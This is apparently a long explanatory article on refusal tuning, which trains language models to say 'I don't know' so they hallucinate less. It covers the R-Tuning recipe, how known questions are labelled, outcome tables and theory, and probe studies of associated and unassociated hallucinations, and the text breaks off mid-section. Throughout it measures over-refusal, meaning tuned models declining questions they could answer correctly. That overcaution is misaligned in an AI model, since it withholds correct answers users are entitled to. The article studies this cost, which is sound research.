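# Refusal tuning against hallucination: when training a model to abstain generalises to unseen errors

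## What refusal tuning is and how its outcomes are counted

Refusal tuning trains a large language model to say "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. Researchers also call it refusal-aware instruction tuning or abstention fine-tuning. It is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are factually wrong or made up. Developers also want the model to decline questions that were not in its training data when it would answer them wrongly.

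A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next token better. The weights come to store many facts, because facts such as the capital of France help the model predict text about France. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. After pre-training, fine-tuning trains the model on far fewer examples, typically questions paired with the responses developers want. When the model processes a question, it represents each token as a vector of numbers and revises that vector layer by layer. It predicts the next token from these vectors, which are called hidden states.

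Almost all of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training, and the people who write fine-tuning questions cannot know which facts a particular model has learned. Suppose a question asks where the tennis player Blaine Willenborg was born, and the answer given is Miami. If the model already knows this, the example only teaches it the format of a reply, but if it doesn't, the example trains it to name a plausible American city with confidence. Every question in an ordinary fine-tuning set comes with an answer, so the model never sees an example of declining to answer when it doesn't know.

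*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), whose recipe most later work follows or modifies, attributes hallucination to this forced answering. In that study, a conventionally fine-tuned model placed Willenborg's birth in New York. The diagnosis has some independent support from three 2024 studies, cited in the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), in which fine-tuning on facts absent from pre-training raised the risk of hallucination.

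### The recipe

R-Tuning starts from a pre-trained model and a set of questions with an answer key. The researchers ask the model every question once and compare its replies with the key. Questions the model answered correctly go into a "certain" set, D1, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set, D0. The researchers then rewrite the training examples, using one of two versions of the method.

The main version, padding, keeps the correct answer in both sets and appends the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", followed by "I am sure" for D1 and "I am unsure" for D0. The other version, replacement, keeps the answers in D1 but replaces those in D0 with an expression such as "It is not known".

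A model tuned by padding still answers every question, so someone has to decide how to treat the answers it marks as unsure. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, count each of them as a refusal. A model tuned by replacement declines instead, which leaves no answer to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because replacement discards correct answers that the model could learn from, and because they can rank the answers when the model gives a confidence with each one. But padding still trains the model to state facts it did not know, the practice they held responsible for guessing, and only adds a warning afterwards.

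The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten examples. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example after seeing the tokens before it, and *T* is the number of tokens. R-Tuning computes the loss on the answer and the expression of confidence, and leaves out the question. If the model gives the word "unsure" a probability of 0.9 where the example has that word, the word contributes about 0.11 to the sum; at a probability of 0.1 it contributes 2.3.

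This formula treats "I am unsure" as a string to predict like any other and has no term for truth or knowledge, so the model can lower its loss by using anything that distinguishes D0 from D1. It might learn to detect a trace of failed recall in its hidden states, as developers hope. It might also rely on the question's topic or the rarity of a name, or memorise the training questions.

Later variants still sort questions by whether the model knows the answer, but they change the training signal. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists several that use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built pairs in which the model's correct answer is preferred over "I don't know" if it knows the answer, and "I don't know" is preferred over its wrong answer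 if it doesn't.

### Deciding what the model knows

A single right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing still guesses right about a quarter of the time, and those questions go into the "certain" set. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that nobody can directly observe what a model knows and that correctness only approximates it. They therefore sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness in word choice, and use the share that are correct as their estimate.

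Labelling a question by that share requires a threshold. Cheng and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and, in their main experiments, counted it as known only if all ten were correct. A question the model gets right seven times out of ten would then be labelled "I don't know", while a threshold of one half would label it as known. So the researcher's choice of threshold sets part of the model's caution before training, and Cheng and colleagues found that the tuned model refuses more when more questions carry the refusal label. Yang and colleagues also tried a version without a threshold for the whole question, in which the seven correct answers enter the training set unchanged and a refusal replaces each of the three wrong ones.

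Another family of methods sorts questions without an answer key and looks at whether repeated answers agree. The unsupervised variant of R-Tuning draws ten answers and computes their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_{j} p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

where *p* is the fraction of the ten answers to question *q* that gave the answer *a<sub>j</sub>*, and the sum runs over the distinct answers. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. An even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.3. Zhang and colleagues then labelled the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure", a proportion that stays the same however much or little the model knows.

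A model can make the same mistake every time, so its answers can agree and still be wrong. If it names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace in ten answers out of ten, the entropy is zero and the question goes into the "certain" set, though a check against the answer key would have caught the error. Labels based on agreement can therefore train the model to refusal only on errors where its answers vary, which limits what it can learn from the training set, regardless of how well refusal generalises.

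### The table of outcomes

After tuning, researchers compare the original and tuned models on the same test questions. An and Xu, and separately Yang and colleagues, sort the questions first by how the original model responded and then by how the tuned model did. The counts below are invented, for a test of 100 questions in which the original model answered every question and got 60 right.

| Original model | Tuned model answers correctly | Tuned model answers wrongly | Tuned model refuses |
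|---|---|---|---|
| Right (60) | 36, answer kept | 2, answer spoiled | 22, over-refusal |
| Wrong (40) | 2, answer gained | 8, error remains | 30, intended refusal |

Over-refusal means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly before tuning. An and Xu leave the cell for gained answers empty in their table, but Yang and colleagues include it because fine-tuning may help a model use knowledge it already had.

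The tuned model in this example answers 48 questions and gets 38 right. Zhang and colleagues define accuracy for a model that can refuse as accuracy on the questions it answers, which here is 79%, up from 60% before tuning. Refusing 52 questions at random would have left accuracy at about 60%, so the model does refuse more often on questions it would have got wrong. But the number of correct answers has fallen from 60 to 38. A model that answered only ten questions, all correctly, would score 100% on this measure and be nearly useless.

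Whether the tuning was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wrong answers fell by 30, from 40 to 10, and right ones fell by 22, so the tuned model is better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.73 times as much harm as a right answer does good (22 divided by 30). That is surely the case for a medical question, but the original model is better for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does no harm. Effective reliability, a measure in the survey by Wen and colleagues, gives right and wrong answers equal weight by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and dividing by all questions. It rises here from 0.20 to 0.28, and for the timid model it drops to 0.10.

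Other measures count the two effects separately. The over-conservativeness score of Yang and colleagues is the share of originally correct questions that the tuned model refuses, here 22 of 60, or 37%. Their prudence score is the share of refusals among questions that the original model failed and the tuned model still does not answer correctly, here 30 of 38, or 79%. Neither score is very informative without the other, since a model that refuses everything has perfect prudence.

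Real results can be as lopsided as the invented ones. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the 2023 model LLaMA-7B got 27% right before tuning. Zhang and colleagues report that after tuning by replacement, it answered fewer than 10% of the questions and got 46% of those right. That is about 4 correct answers per 100 questions, down from 27. But 27% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so most of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The usual count of over-refusal includes these, so it overstates the loss of knowledge wherever guessing is easy.

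### Three kinds of question a model should decline

The recipe produces refusal labels only for questions that have an answer the model being trained doesn't know. One example is "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?" A larger model may well know that the answer is physics, so whether the question should be refused depends on the model.

No model can correctly answer a question with a false premise as worded. FalseQA, a dataset of such questions, includes one that asks why mice can catch cats. A model needs the relevant knowledge to respond well, and correcting the mistake is much more useful than saying "I don't know". There are also questions that nobody can answer, such as who will win a football tournament forty years from now. The wording often shows that these are unanswerable, so a model could learn to spot them without recognising what it doesn't know.

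Studies often pool these. Zhang and colleagues tested their tuned models on false premises, invented concepts and questions without known answers, and took high refusal rates on all of them as evidence of one general ability. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, covers six scenarios that, according to *AgentAbstain* (2026), range from unknown answers and false premises to underspecified questions and stale data. Studies also classify similar questions differently. Zhang and colleagues treat a question about a non-existent creature as unanswerable, whereas Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, treat a question about who wrote a non-existent novel as a limit of the model's knowledge.

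Pooling unanswerable questions with questions whose answers the model doesn't know makes the evidence harder to interpret. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions, because there are no correct answers to lose. Pooling also hides what the model has learned, since success on the question about mice that catch cats may not carry over to the one about DuBridge. Wen and colleagues treat safety refusal, in which a model declines a request because it is harmful, separately from refusal for lack of knowledge.

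### What unseen errors would have to share

A model's wrong answers differ in origin. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two wrong answers about birthplaces. A model that has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may give Portland as her birthplace. This is an unassociated hallucination, which owes little to anything the model has learned about the subject. A model may also give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because he began his political career there and the training text often mentions the city with his name. This is an associated hallucination, produced by a strong learned association with the subject. The association is a spurious correlation, a regularity in the training data that often predicts an answer but does not determine it.

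When questions are labelled by correctness, both go into D0 and get the same refusal. Cheang and colleagues argue that the refusal can carry over to new cases only if the hallucinated outputs in the training data share a feature pattern that the model can learn. Researchers can look for such a pattern with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict, for instance, whether its next answer will be correct. They can also test the tuned model in-domain, on new questions from the same source as the training questions, and out-of-domain, on questions from a different source, where topic and phrasing help less.

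The central question about refusal tuning is what an unseen error must share with the training errors for the model to refuse it. If wrong answers in general share some internal feature that right answers lack, a few thousand examples might be enough to teach a model to decline most of its errors. But training on one wrong answer, such as Portland, would not teach the model to refuse another, such as Chicago, if the two have nothing else in common inside the model.

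## The theory of why learned refusal should spread to new questions

A tuned model computes the first word of its reply from the hidden state at the end of the question, so whether it answers or refuses depends on where that vector lies. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and *b* is a constant that sets how readily the model refuses. Fine-tuning adjusts *w* and *b* until most questions in D0 fall on the refusing side of the boundary and most questions in D1 fall on the other. Real fine-tuning also changes how the model computes *h*, and the boundary need not be flat. But even in the simple picture, the model refuses an unseen question only if its hidden state falls on the refusing side of a boundary that training fitted to other questions.

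### Two conditions on the errors

Cheang and colleagues require the training errors to share a feature pattern, which involves two conditions. The hidden states behind wrong answers must resemble one another, or a boundary fitted to some of them will miss the rest. They must also differ from the hidden states behind correct answers, or the model will refuse both the questions it would get wrong and those it would get right, or refuse neither.

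An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether hallucinations differ from correct answers. Suppose the signal *w · h* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for correct answers, 0 for associated hallucinations such as Chicago, and 2 for unassociated hallucinations such as Portland. A model that refuses whenever the signal exceeds 1 declines 16% of the correct answers, 16% of the associated hallucinations and 84% of the unassociated ones. The last column of the table assumes 100 questions, of which the untuned model answers 60 correctly and produces 20 hallucinations of each kind.

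| Refuse above | Correct answers refused | Associated hallucinations refused | Unassociated hallucinations refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 50% | 66% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| −1 | 84% | 84% | 99.9% | 75% |

At every threshold, the model refuses associated hallucinations and correct answers at the same rate. It therefore keeps three correct answers for every associated hallucination, and accuracy can't rise above 75% however often it refuses. The associated hallucinations in this example resemble one another, since their signals all cluster around 0, but the signals for correct answers cluster there too.

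Errors can also differ from correct answers without resembling one another. Suppose wrong answers about birthplaces raise one signal, and wrong answers about chemistry raise an unrelated one. A model tuned only on birthplaces would refuse the chemistry questions it would get wrong no more often than those it would get right, even though a rule that used the chemistry signal would catch most of the errors.

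These two failures need different remedies. Adding chemistry questions to the training set would fix the second example, but no choice of questions would fix the first unless tuning made the model compute some new signal. Cheang and colleagues give both explanations for the weak refusal they observed on associated hallucinations, citing overlap with correct answers in their introduction and the diversity of the hallucinations in their section on refusal tuning. More varied training data should help if diversity is the whole problem, but will mostly add over-refusal if the problem is overlap.

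### One common feature or several

Without a common feature, a developer could try to cover each kind of error with its own training examples. In the invented case with two unrelated signals, a model that refuses when either signal exceeds 1 catches 87% of both birthplace and chemistry errors. But it also declines 29% of correct answers, up from 16%, because each correct answer has two chances to trigger a refusal. With ten such signals, it would decline 82%. Raising the thresholds reduces refusals of correct answers but lets more errors through. The model also does not improve on kinds of error missing from the training examples, which are the ones refusal tuning is supposed to catch.

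So it matters whether errors from different sources have anything in common, and the evidence from probes is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes linear probes trained separately on several tasks to predict whether an answer is correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and a probe worked on another task only if its direction was close to that of the other task's probe. The paper calls these directions nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0. The probes could therefore still share a component.

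Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found evidence of one. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on three other datasets. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Across eight models, the probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66. When the researchers trained on several datasets together and tested on one they had left out, the scores for the five instruction-tuned models rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. This improvement on unfamiliar data suggests that the directions have something in common.

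However, the three GPT-2 models in the study gained at most about five points. All three are small and none has had instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning. Cho and colleagues also supplied the right and wrong answers themselves. A refusal-tuned model has to detect an error it is about to make, which may be harder.

Variety in the training data probably helps by ruling out shortcuts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for telling true statements from false ones in two Llama 2 models. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored 7% (in the 13-billion-parameter model) and 55% (in the 70-billion one) on statements that one number is smaller than another, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on both kinds of statement scored 97% in both models on Spanish–English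 translations, where a classifier that used only the wording got 49%. The smaller model's "larger than" probe had probably learned to detect whether the first number was bigger. That rule works on every "larger than" statement and fails on every "smaller than" one, so a probe trained on both has to track something closer to truth.

How well a correctness probe transfers to new datasets depends on the model as well as the data. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for a Llama model beat the majority-class baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on others. Probes for Gemma and Qwen models scored below the baseline, on average, on new datasets.

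Training can also teach a model to refuse based on a feature unrelated to its knowledge. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because the model had learned to refuse only when told that it could.

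### Falling back on the response to unfamiliar questions

The strongest reason to expect refusal to spread comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a question unfamiliar if it needs concepts that the pre-trained model doesn't have. For a familiar question, the model already has an association between question and answer, which fine-tuning can use. An unfamiliar question offers no such association. Short of memorising the example, the model can only reduce its loss by learning which responses tend to go with unfamiliar questions in general. Its best "blind guess" is

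$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where *D*<sub>unf</sub> is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the response that the developers attached to example *i*, and 𝓛 is the loss. The question does not appear in the formula, so the same guess serves for every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues propose that the model learns this guess in fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever it meets an unfamiliar question later.

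With cross-entropy loss, the best blind guess matches the mix of responses in the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, the model minimises its average loss, at 0.69, by giving each of those letters a probability of one half. Giving all four letters equal probability would raise the loss to 1.39. If every unfamiliar example has the response "I don't know", the blind guess can bring the loss down to zero. Memorising individual examples would then not reduce the loss any further, so refusal should be much easier to learn than the missing facts.

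*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* gives this some independent support. In its experiments, models learned fine-tuning examples with new facts much more slowly than examples that fit what they already knew.

Kang and colleagues tested their proposal on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, by changing only the responses attached to unfamiliar examples. On MMLU, they scored a question as more unfamiliar the less probability the pre-trained model gave to the right answer. They fine-tuned one model with all four letters appearing equally often as responses to unfamiliar examples, and another with only B and C as those responses. Both models tended to predict the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second's over B and C.

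The test closest to refusal tuning used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. Here the researchers drew twelve answers from the pre-trained model and used the number of wrong ones as the unfamiliarity score. They then trained three models:

| Training responses | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More wrong answers |
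| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More refusals |
| The same number of "I don't know" responses, but not tied to unfamiliarity | No change in how often it refused |

The last row is the important control. The second and third models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose refusals were paired with unfamiliar questions learned when to refuse. If the models had simply learned to refuse a certain share of the time, these two would have behaved alike.

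The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its responses. Both scoring schemes gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when the score for abstaining was −3, and increasingly abstained when it was 0.

An earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), suggests how such a fallback could arise inside a network. The researchers studied image and text classifiers on eight datasets. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant. The weights respond strongly to patterns that were common in training, so an unusual input produces a weaker result, which shrinks further from layer to layer. By the end, the constants largely determine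 the output, and the researchers found that this output is roughly the best answer one could give without seeing the input.

That answer is to abstain only if the training makes it so. In one experiment with ten image classes, a correct label earned +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. Picking a class without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average, so a network trained to predict these rewards abstained more as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, whose training never included abstaining as a correct output, almost never abstained. Kang, Setlur and colleagues also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. Their proofs cover only a simplified class of networks.

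If language models work this way, errors on unfamiliar questions meet both conditions. The model lacks a useful association in every such case, which makes these errors similar to one another and different from correct answers. The topic shouldn't matter, so a model tuned on questions about tennis players could learn to refuse questions about obscure chemists.

But the experiments don't test whether refusal spreads to questions from other sources, because Kang, Wallace and colleagues deliberately drew their test and training questions from the same source to isolate the effect of missing knowledge. They also say that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and leaves open the "middle ground" of partial familiarity. In 2026, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* still described the effect of training data on abstention during realistic fine-tuning as underexplored.

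Another problem is that the unfamiliarity score counts wrong answers rather than missing associations. If the pre-trained model names Chicago as Obama's birthplace twelve times out of twelve, the question gets the highest possible score, the same as a question about a complete unknown. But the model has a strong but wrong association in this case, so the argument for a blind guess no longer applies. The published curves average over all questions with similar scores, so if associated hallucinations were a minority of them, the model could fail to refuse on most of these without changing the trend.

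### Why a learner that generalises is confident about facts it has not seen

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses errors of this associated kind in a simple mathematical model. Each question is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and each answer is either +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere, the correlated region, a question's position predicts its answer, much as a surname may predict nationality. The answer is +1 with 99% probability in one half of that region and −1 with 99% probability in the other. Apart from thin margins at the boundaries, the rest of the sphere is a noisy region where +1 and −1 are equally likely, so a learner can only memorise the answers one at a time.

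The average answer at a point is therefore 0.98 or −0.98 in the correlated region (0.99 minus 0.01) and 0 in the noisy one. This is the best prediction for a fact that the learner hasn't seen. The learner is kernel regression, which predicts the answer at a new point from the answers at training points, weighted by a measure of similarity called the kernel. It chooses the function

$$f = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$$

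where *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the training points and their answers, *N* is their number, and the second term penalises functions that vary too sharply. With λ at zero, the learner chooses the smoothest function that fits every training answer exactly.

The size of the output, |*f*(*x*)|, serves as the learner's confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if the confidence is below a fixed threshold. Ideally it would accept facts from the training set and flag guesses about other facts. Wang and colleagues prove how three versions of the learner behave as the training set grows:

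| Learner | Seen facts, noisy region | Unseen facts, noisy region | Unseen facts, correlated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression with a penalty (λ above 0) | Not confident | Not confident | Confident |
| A kernel so narrow that points barely influence one another | Confident | Not confident | Not confident |
| Exact fit that still predicts well elsewhere | Confident | Not confident | Confident |

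The narrow kernel makes detection trivial, but the learner has only stored its training set and can't predict anything else. The main theorem concerns the exact fit in the last row and assumes "benign overfitting", in which a learner reproduces even the random answers in its training set without much harm to its predictions elsewhere. Kernel regression can achieve this if the number of dimensions grows with the data, or if the kernel has a sharp spike at each training point. Confidence on unseen facts then approaches 0.98 in the correlated region and 0 in the noisy one, so any threshold below 0.98 accepts the guesses in the correlated region. The proof bounds the average error over the sphere, so it supports the conclusion for nearly all new points but not every one.

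Around a new point in the positive half of the correlated region, about 99% of the training answers are +1. A learner that generalises has to use those answers, so it confidently predicts +1 for a fact it has never seen. To have low confidence there, it would have to ignore a pattern that nearly always holds.

That confidence is also well founded, so the theorem is less damning than it may sound. The learner's guesses in the correlated region are right 99% of the time, and refusing all of them would lose 99 correct answers for each error avoided. Wang and colleagues count a confident answer about an unseen fact as a hallucination even when it is right. They show that the rare exceptions, such as a person with a Russian surname who was born elsewhere, get the same confidence as people who fit the pattern. A weaker correlation would be easier to handle. If position predicted the answer only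 70% of the time, confidence on unseen facts would settle at 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag them.

Refusal tuning need not rely on confidence alone and could use any other trace that a memorised fact leaves. In the noisy region, training on a fact raises the learner's confidence from about 0 to 1. In the correlated region, training on a fact that follows the pattern raises it only from about 0.98 to 1, because the learner could already predict the answer and had little left to memorise. A threshold between 0.98 and 1 could in principle separate seen from unseen facts, but a refusal rule would have to detect a difference of 0.02.

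Unlike this learner, a language model predicts words from a large vocabulary and develops its own representation of a question during training, whereas the sphere and the kernel are fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues connect the two through a result that extremely wide neural networks, including transformers (the architecture behind current language models), behave like kernel regression during training. But that result holds in the limit of infinite width, where the network's kernel stays constant. In a small check with ordinary fully connected networks, confidence did become a worse guide to hallucination as the correlated region grew.

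The biggest gap is that the theorem doesn't include refusal training. It applies a fixed threshold to the learner's output, while refusal tuning fits a new boundary to hidden states, which may hold information that the output doesn't. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that refusal tuning must fail on associated hallucinations. Evidence on that has to come from hidden-state measurements and training experiments, including Wang and colleagues' own.

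## Measurements inside models: which errors look alike

Cheang and colleagues measured whether wrong answers resemble one another inside a model and whether they differ from correct ones. They turned each of 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, into an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The missing ending was the name of the person's father, mother or spouse, or their date of birth. Two open models from 2024, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed every sentence.

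The choice of facts limits what the results can show. The test did not include birthplaces, so the example of Obama and Chicago only illustrates the idea. The researchers also left out facts that a model can often guess from the wording, such as citizenship, so the results do not cover errors based on surname and nationality, the example Wang and colleagues used for their correlated region.

### Sorting errors by their reliance on the subject

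When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers gather what it has learned about them in the hidden states of the name. Its middle layers pass this to the last token of the prompt through attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its upper layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues ran each sentence a second time with the attention from the name blocked. If the prediction barely changed, it can't have depended much on what the model had learned about that person.

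They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\frac12\sum_t Q(t)\ln\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

where *P*(*t*) and *Q*(*t*) are the probabilities of token *t* with and without the attention from the name. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 0.69 if they have no token in common. Suppose only two answers are possible. If blocking the name lowers the probability of one of them from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If it lowers it from 30% to 20%, the divergence is 0.007.

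The threshold was the mean divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it count as associated hallucinations, and the rest count as unassociated.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but their share depends heavily on how well known the person is. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. In the least viewed group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most viewed group, 52% were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones.

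Cheang and colleagues point out that associated hallucinations may make up a substantial share of the errors users see, because people tend to ask about well-known subjects. But even in the most viewed group, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common as associated ones.

### Similarity and overlap

The hidden state of the last token shows why the two kinds of hallucination differ. In LLaMA's early layers, this state is nearly the same for every sentence because the sentences share their wording. The average cosine similarity within each category is about 0.9. The middle layers then add information about the person. By layer 25 of 32, the similarity has dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. The model has little information to add about an unfamiliar person, so the hidden state stays close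 to what the wording alone produces.

These similarities measure only how much errors resemble one another. To test whether errors differ from correct answers, Cheang and colleagues used the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A value near 1 means the two groups are well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap. For LLaMA, the coefficient was 0.40 when comparing unassociated hallucinations with correct answers, and 0.002 for associated hallucinations.

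So unassociated hallucinations meet both conditions for refusal training to generalise, while associated ones seem to meet neither. But the silhouette coefficient uses distance across all dimensions, so it could miss a difference along a single direction that a trained probe could find.

### How well detectors separate the two kinds

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers, and the curve plots one rate against the other. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC that Cho and colleagues used. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect detector.

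Cheang and colleagues trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested it on 200 of each. For comparison, they also tried two simple numbers, the probability of the answer and the person's popularity. The results for LLaMA, averaged over five random splits, were:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
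| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Mistral's last-token probe scored 0.92 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.63 for associated ones. Checking whether repeated answers agree gave the same pattern in both models, with scores of about 0.84 and 0.62.

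If the signal is normally distributed, as in the previous section's invented example, an AUROC of 0.93 means that the averages for errors and correct answers are about 2.1 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.69 means they are about 0.7 apart. The example assumed a gap of 2 for unassociated hallucinations, which was about right, and 0 for associated ones, which was too pessimistic.

A gap of 0.7 is still too small to be of much use. At a moderate threshold, LLaMA's last-token probe for unassociated hallucinations flagged 87% of them and 7.5% of correct answers. The probe for associated hallucinations flagged 60% of them and 32% of correct answers. At those rates, across LLaMA's full set of answers, the first probe would catch about 6,400 errors and lose about 260 correct answers, while the second would catch about 850 errors and lose about 1,100 correct answers.

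Training on both kinds together didn't solve the problem. Detection of unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8 when the training set mixed the two, though the mixed set also contained fewer unassociated examples. Cheang and colleagues then trained models to refuse each kind separately, with much better results on unassociated hallucinations.

### What the labels build in

Some of these findings follow from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They report that information flows from the name to the last token as strongly in associated hallucinations as in correct answers. But they had selected associated hallucinations because blocking that flow affected them strongly, and they acknowledge that the result is expected.

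The same selection probably affects the scores based on probability. Blocking the name can cause a large shift only if the model's prediction was already concentrated on a few answers, so the threshold favours confident errors. This would help explain why the probability of the answer doesn't separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. In Mistral the AUROC was 0.46, so the model tended to be slightly more confident in associated hallucinations than in correct answers.

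Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's output is more convincing. In LLaMA's middle layers, the hidden states of the name were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and about 5% smaller for unassociated ones. The popularity figures support the same conclusion. They also weaken another objection, that a wrong answer may depend on the spelling of a name rather than on anything learned about the person. For example, a model could guess a Russian first name for the father of anyone with a Russian surname. If such guesses often crossed the threshold, associated hallucinations should be common among obscure people. They were only 1% of answers in the least viewed group.

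A more serious problem is that Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by reliance on the subject but left the correct answers in one group. The threshold is the mean reliance for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and about half would if the distribution were roughly symmetrical. They don't report how many did. The correct answers below the threshold rely on the subject as little as some unassociated hallucinations do, so a model that learned to refuse whenever reliance is low would also refuse questions it had answered correctly.

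The probe wrongly flags only 7.5% of correct answers, which suggests that this loss is limited. If half the correct answers were below the threshold and the probe detected only which side of it an answer was on, it would flag about half of them. Perhaps most unassociated hallucinations are far below the threshold and most correct answers are near or above it, or perhaps the hidden states contain information about more than reliance.

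Detection of associated hallucinations may look better than it is because the correct answers were not split at the threshold. Associated hallucinations all lie above it, while correct answers lie on both sides. If half the correct answers were below it, a probe that detected only which side an answer was on could score 0.75. The labels could therefore account for some or all of the observed 0.69. Comparing associated hallucinations only with correct answers above the threshold would settle this.

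The threshold also divides a continuous scale, so two errors with almost the same divergence can get different labels. Borderline cases in both groups make the groups look more alike than the extremes are. The categories are useful for comparing averages, but they don't show that models make two separate kinds of error.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Other researchers have found signs that models do represent what they know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

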